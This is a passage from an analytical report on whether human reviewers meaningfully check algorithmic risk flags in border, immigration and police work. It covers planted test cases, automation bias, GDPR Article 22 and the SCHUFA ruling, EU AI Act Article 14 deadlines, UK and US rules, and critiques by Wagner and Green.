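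Requiring officers to give reasons would probably help most if they had to name a relevant fact that the score did not use. This would discourage them from counting the same arrests twice. Sometimes an honest officer would have to admit there was no such fact, which would be useful for a supervisor to know before anyone detained the person.

### Planted cases for officers who review people

Planted test cases have the best record of these remedies, because TIP has operated for years and screeners' TIP scores predict their results in covert tests. Much of the method would also work for flags on people. A passenger data unit could insert a match between two people with similar names and different dates of birth. An immigration department could insert a removal case with a new human rights claim that appears in only one database. The reviewer should reject the recommendation in both cases, and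 the agency would know how often reviewers do so.

Agencies should also plant cases in which the flag is right. Otherwise, officers could pass every test by rejecting everything.

Planted tests might produce too few results to compare individual officers. The German passenger data unit handles about 2,470 matches a year per staff member. If it planted tests at the 2.9% rate used at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, each person would see about 72 a year. That is fewer than the 93 that allowed only a rough comparison between baggage screeners, though flags on people might need more or fewer. The unit as a whole would collect about 7,200 results a year, which is plenty to estimate its overall error rate and to compare, say, name matches with alerts on passports. The agency should therefore be slower to discipline individuals over these results than to change a procedure that fails across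 the unit.

Planted files can test whether an officer notices a missing document or a contradiction, but not how well the officer predicts behaviour, because a fictional case has no real outcome to check against. For example, nobody can be certain that a fictional visa applicant would have gone home on time. Officers may also recognise the planted files, as screeners recognise some threat image projection (TIP) images, so the agency would have to keep replacing them.

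### More time and fewer false alarms

European rules require baggage screeners to take a break of at least 10 minutes from X-ray images after viewing them for about 20 minutes. Few officers who review risk flags have comparable protection, though their mistakes can harm someone far more than a missed flight would.

There is reasonable evidence that people defer more to automation when they are rushed. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports this effect, and the workload studies that Huegli and colleagues cite suggest the same. These studies don't establish how many minutes an officer needs to review an immigration file. An agency could find out by giving randomly chosen officers half as many cases and comparing their results on planted test cases with those of other officers.

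Reducing false alarms saves reviewers time without requiring more staff. It may also make them take the remaining alarms more seriously, as the screeners did when 50% of the alarms were correct instead of 30%. But that version of the software found only 60% of explosives, compared with 86% for the other version, so an agency would need a more accurate system, not just a stricter threshold.

### Explanations

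Green and Chen also tested explanations that listed the features that had raised or lowered each score. They hoped the explanations would stop people from counting those features twice. Participants who saw explanations were more accurate than people who had no score, but they still could not judge how accurate the score was, and their responses still differed by the defendant's race. Earlier research that Green and Chen review found that varying the explanation did not change people's accuracy.

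Teaching reviewers about the software in general may not be enough either. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about a system that detects prohibited items. The detailed group did better on a factual test but was no better at explaining why the system had been right or wrong about particular images. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

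Explanations can still help a reviewer find a specific mistake. If ICE's supervisors had seen that a "medium danger" rating came from two traffic offences, they could have decided that it didn't justify detention. A list of reasons is most useful when reviewers can check each one against other evidence and have the power to act on what they find. Staufer and colleagues suggest that screeners should also practise on examples of the system's decisions, to learn what kinds of mistake it makes before they encounter one at work.

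## What the law counts as real human involvement

Airports measure whether screeners catch planted bombs, but the law rarely requires an agency to measure whether its officers catch mistaken flags. Most of the rules depend on the simpler question of whether a person took a real part in the decision. This determines which rights the flagged person has, and an agency usually has fewer duties if it can say that an officer decided.

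### Article 22 and the rule for police data

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Border and immigration agencies would normally need such a law, because they have no contract with the people they screen, and those people are seldom free to refuse consent.

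A separate law, Directive 2016/680, covers police work on crime. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these restrictions are similar to those in Article 22. Unlike Article 22, however, the directive makes no exception for consent, and it also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin or religion. National security work falls outside both laws.

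Europe's data protection authorities have said that an agency cannot escape these rules by having an officer click "approve" on every case, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Their joint guidance, which Wagner (2019) quotes in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, requires the reviewer to have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and does not accept a token gesture. The UK's regulator took the same position in 2020, saying that a decision "rubber-stamped" by a human could still fall under Article 22.

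The guidance also covers what the reviewer must look at. The 2017 draft that Wagner quotes refers to "all the available input and output data", whereas the final version refers to all the relevant data. Under the draft, an ETIAS officer could just reread the kitchen worker's application. The final version also covers her return ticket and a letter from her employer, because they are relevant, but it doesn't specify how hard the officer must try to obtain them.

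The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies such as Frontex, goes further. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts human involvement as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. The paper also recommends that organisations presume a system is deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that used software to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers chose between charging a suspect and offering a rehabilitation programme, but frequently followed the rating.

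The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, although frequent agreement alone doesn't prove such bias. The presumption is useful because it would require the agency to show that its officers were exercising judgement. But the presumption isn't binding, since the EDPS states that the paper offers no legal interpretation.

### The credit score that counted as a decision

The leading case on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

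In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) applied three conditions for an automated decision: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and the credit agency SCHUFA had automatically calculated one for OQ, a loan applicant. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the score is itself an automated decision, even though the lender has the final say.

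The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling also strengthened people's position against government agencies. The judges treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so an agency can breach it even if nobody complains. They also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. Article 22 itself spells out those rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent.

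### Applying the ruling to a security flag

Suppose software flags 100 of 10,000 visa applicants and officers refuse 95 of those 100. A flag then almost always leads to a refusal, as a low credit score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The officers may also know as little about how the flag was calculated as the bank knew about the score. A court could reasonably treat the flag as the decision.

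Suppose instead that officers refuse only 30 of the 100 flagged applicants and approve the 9,900 unflagged ones without a closer look. The flag no longer settles the outcome, so the SCHUFA reasoning probably doesn't apply. Yet all 30 might have received visas if the software hadn't flagged them. The ruling does much less for people whose flag only exposes them to closer scrutiny than for those whose flag leads almost automatically to a refusal.

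Most German passenger matches would fall outside the SCHUFA ruling, since officers discarded about 59% of them in 2025. The harm score the Home Office used for GPS tagging is much closer to SCHUFA's credit score, because it set a minimum period that the caseworker was not supposed to change. British courts no longer have to follow new EU rulings, though they may take them into account.

Even in the EU, an agency would have several arguments against applying SCHUFA to a flag. If the same agency calculates the score and makes the decision, it has all the information it needs to explain the decision, so the gap that worried the judges doesn't arise. This argument would be weaker for ETIAS, where Frontex writes the screening rules and national officers decide on the applications. The effect of a flag may also be too small for the ruling to apply. A refused visa or a night in detention is clearly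 significant, but a few questions at the airport may not be.

The police directive's wording is close to Article 22's, which favours reading the two alike, but SCHUFA concerned only the GDPR. The directive also gives people no right to learn the logic of an automated decision, so a court couldn't say, as the CJEU did about credit scores, that a narrow reading would defeat that right.

Proving that an agency "draws strongly" on a flag may be harder still. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding about banks and set no percentage. A migrant's lawyer would need to know how often flags lead to adverse decisions, and agencies such as the Home Office don't publish that. Even a high rate wouldn't prove that officers defer to the software, because officers who interview every applicant might also find that 95 of 100 flags are justified.

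Even if the claimant won, the flag might still be lawful, because EU law expressly provides for ETIAS screening. Treating the flag as a decision would therefore mainly strengthen the applicant's rights to have it explained and to challenge it.

### What the AI Act requires of a reviewer's screen

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with human review partly through the design of the software. Under the current text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

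- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely

Article 14's override requirement would rule out a high-risk tool whose reviewers can only approve its output. The clause on automation bias is weaker because it concerns awareness, and Green cites research in which training reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A supplier might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, but a screen that has officers record their own view before the flag appears would probably help them more. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require anyone to count the errors that reviewers miss.

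The rule is stricter when a system identifies people from biometric data, for example by comparing a face with a database. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify the match separately before the agency acts on it. In the 2026 face-matching experiment, reviewers accepted 21% of the false matches that had passed the strictest thresholds. Two such reviewers would both accept only about 4% of those matches (0.21 × 0.21) if their mistakes were unrelated, but the figure could be close to 21% if the same lookalikes fooled both of them.

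EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to arrest or detention. An exception is easy to defend at a busy border gate, where a second examiner might double the staff needed for a check that takes seconds, but harder to defend when a detective has days to compare a suspect with security footage. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

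### Which tools the Act covers, and from when

Statewatch's *Annex I* lists high-risk police uses that include assessing whether somebody is likely to commit a crime or become a victim of one. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* refers to four more high-risk uses in that field. Some systems on the list can avoid the high-risk label, for instance if they only do preparatory work. But the European Commission's examples for law enforcement explain that this exemption doesn't apply when a risk assessment involves profiling. A police force therefore can't avoid the label for such a tool by pointing out that an officer makes the final decision.

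Simple screening software may fall outside the EU's AI Act, which covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Spain's VioGén, which adds up preset weights, and Germany's passenger data screening, which uses patterns officials write in advance, might be exempt for this reason. But the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that some systems built on rules from human experts also count as AI, so the status of such tools is uncertain. The GDPR has no such limit, so even a crude checklist can produce an automated decision under it.

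The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses, including policing and migration. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the longer deadlines for systems already in service.

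| High-risk AI system | Deadline for meeting Article 14 |
|---|---|
| Enters service on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Already in use by a public authority before then | 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
| Part of a large EU border or police database, and in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The Commission's FAQ page gives the end of 2030 as the deadline for public authorities as well, but the amended Act sets it at 2 August 2030. A border agency that installs a risk tool in 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applies.

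The databases in the last row, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X*, include ETIAS and the Schengen Information System, which holds police and border alerts. If ETIAS launches after 2 August 2027, any AI in its screening software will lose the extension to the end of 2030.

One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards for complying with the Act were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Suppliers therefore still have no official standard for testing whether a system can be "effectively overseen".

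### The UK's new definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general ban in Article 22 and lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

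The same Act puts the regulators' idea of real involvement into law. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This definition will matter for Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's tools. Ministers can also specify by regulation when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. They could use this power to rule out reviews done without access to the evidence, or to approve a procedure that takes an officer a few seconds.

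Police have similar rules, with an extra exception. They can withhold the safeguards when necessary to protect, for example, an investigation or national security, but someone must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. This review may therefore happen without the person concerned knowing about it or being able to offer evidence.

### "A principal basis" in US policy

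The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Its agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum requires safeguards for high-impact AI, including an impact assessment, adequate staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them. Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, notes that most of these protections began under President Biden.

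A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that some kinds of tools are high-impact. In its AI inventory, DHS argued that several tools of these kinds were not high-impact, because it did not fully rely on their output when making decisions or taking action.

That argument applies a stricter test than the memorandum does. "A principal basis" allows for more than one, so an agency can rely partly on an officer's judgement and still use the AI output as a principal basis. ICE supervisors also made their own decisions, at least formally, yet releases fell by roughly half when the agency changed its risk software in 2017.

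Froude's main example is a surveillance tower that detects people, vehicles and animals near the border. When the software classifies an object as probably a person, it alerts agents. DHS says the tower "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

DHS has a point about what happens after the alert, because agents who reach the spot can see whether the object is a person or a cow, and they still have to question the person before they know whether an arrest is justified. But the alert is a principal basis for sending them, and Froude argues that even an encounter with armed agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights.

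She also argues that people can't review an AI output without it influencing them. The face-matching experiments support this, but the argument is too broad to serve as a legal test, since almost any information influences the person who reads it. The stronger objection is that the DHS approach is circular. The department avoids the high-impact label by pointing to its reviewers, and without that label the memorandum doesn't require it to train those reviewers or assess the tool's impact.

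### Officers who are liable but not in control

Wagner calls a system "quasi-automated" if it includes people only to rubber-stamp its results. His examples include police who search travellers after software has analysed passenger records and social media. An officer can in theory ignore the software's suggestion, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely, partly because police use the results of searches to improve the system. This gives a search a purpose even when the officer expects to find nothing.

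His evidence for this is thin. It includes conversations with people who know the field and a 2014 Frontex estimate that a border guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. That estimate describes ordinary border checks, whereas the German unit has time to examine matches before it passes them on. But the officer who meets the traveller usually did not review the match, and may assume the unit had good reasons for passing it on.

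Wagner suggests looking for seven signs of quasi-automation:

- too little time for the task
- too few qualifications
- heavy personal liability if something goes wrong
- little support, such as psychological help with disturbing work
- a system that makes the officer adapt to it
- missing information
- no real authority to change the result, or very rare disagreement

These signs are more practical than the word "meaningful", and an inspector could check most of them in a day. Rare disagreement is the least reliable sign. If an agency treated a low override rate as proof of quasi-automation, its officers might start overriding correct flags to reach an acceptable rate.

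Liability is the most original item on the list. Wagner argues that organisations sometimes keep a person in the process to have somebody to blame. He wants the rules on full automation to cover quasi-automated systems too, and thinks officers with little control should have little liability. He points to EU aviation law, which protects front-line staff from punishment for mistakes in line with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence. A similar rule might encourage officers to report flags they had wrongly approved.

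### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green, who also ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for meaningful involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most research suggests they cannot. People struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and they often make the result worse when they depart from it.

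Green argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable. He cites *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court acknowledged doubts about the score but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court should have examined whether it was good enough.

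He also argues that oversight shifts blame from senior officials and suppliers to the officer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a black man because of a face recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the police who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work rather than face recognition, though he had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives deserved some of the blame, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

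Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, showing that the tool is reliable, that it doesn't violate basic rights, and that the decisions it informs don't depend too heavily on individual judgement. If the agency relied on human review, it would need evidence that the review works, ideally from experiments with lay people and then with the officials who would use the tool. It would also have to keep monitoring those officials' decisions after adoption.

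The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The demand for evidence is the strongest part of this proposal. It would have forced ICE to test, before the national launch, whether supervisors improved on its risk score. Public approval is less certain to protect the people being screened. Security agencies will resist publishing how their tools work, and most foreigners whom border software flags cannot vote in the country that uses it.

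### What people would lose without review

Green acknowledges in his own article that child-protection staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors, which supports his critics. Untrained volunteers also caught most of the false face matches. So reviewers can protect people when they have useful evidence.

Much of the research Green cites tests whether a person and an algorithm together do better than the algorithm alone. But someone who has been wrongly flagged cares about whether anybody can remove the flag. In the earlier example of a million travellers, the software wrongly flagged 9,999 people. Even a poor reviewer who cleared only a fifth of them would spare about 2,000 people, though the reviewer might also clear a real threat by mistake.

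An individual review can also deal with facts that no advance assessment could foresee, such as a lost passport that its owner has since found. Green himself rejects simply removing human oversight and letting algorithms operate alone.

The remaining disagreement is about what governments would do if they couldn't promise a human check. If an agency would use the software anyway, even a weak review helps the people it flags. But if the promise persuades ministers or judges to accept a bad tool, the review may expose more people to false flags than it rescues. Green's concern is realistic, because British police forces cited human review to justify keeping face recognition settings they knew were biased. The best response is to keep the individual check and also require evidence about the tool and the reviewers.

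### How a flagged person can respond

Suppose officers take a man aside for questioning every time he flies into an EU country. The cause might be a pattern in his bookings, a police alert on someone with the same name, or chance.

A flagged person's first problem is finding out about the flag. Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell people about solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic. These duties don't apply if an officer took a meaningful part in the decision, so a real human review can leave the flagged person knowing less about the software. He can still ask an agency whether it holds data on him. For police data, the law lets states restrict the answer to protect investigations or security, and police can withhold even the reasons for a refusal. If he is the target of a covert check, they may tell him nothing useful.

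He may eventually be able to use the AI Act to get reasons. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that an agency takes "on the basis of" a listed high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when an officer made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights, and routine questioning may not meet that test. AlgoSoc notes that this right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide an explanation. EU and national law can also make exceptions. The right will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the rules defining high-risk systems start to apply.

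Seeing the data may help a flagged person more than an explanation of the software would. If the alert gives a different date of birth, he can show that the police want somebody else. If the police refuse access, he can ask the data protection authority to check the file for him, but it may tell him only that it has made the necessary checks. In the UK, the Home Office can also withhold personal data if disclosure would prejudice immigration control.

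His options for contesting the result also depend on who made the decision. If it was solely automated, he can normally demand that a person look at it. Green points out that this remedy comes after the harm and depends on the victim knowing about it. If an officer made the decision, he has to use an ordinary appeal or complaint. In the United States, a person can appeal under M-25-21 only if the agency accepts that its tool is high-impact.

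A complaint to a data protection authority is cheaper than a lawsuit, and the CJEU confirmed in the SCHUFA case that courts can fully review the authority's decision. But a complaint can take years. OQ complained in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The case then still had to return to the German court.

People can sometimes clear themselves without learning anything about the software. The man at the airport can prove his date of birth, and Angela Lipps used her bank records to clear herself after a face recognition system matched her. A prediction is much harder to disprove. An ETIAS applicant, for example, can't prove that she would have gone home on time.
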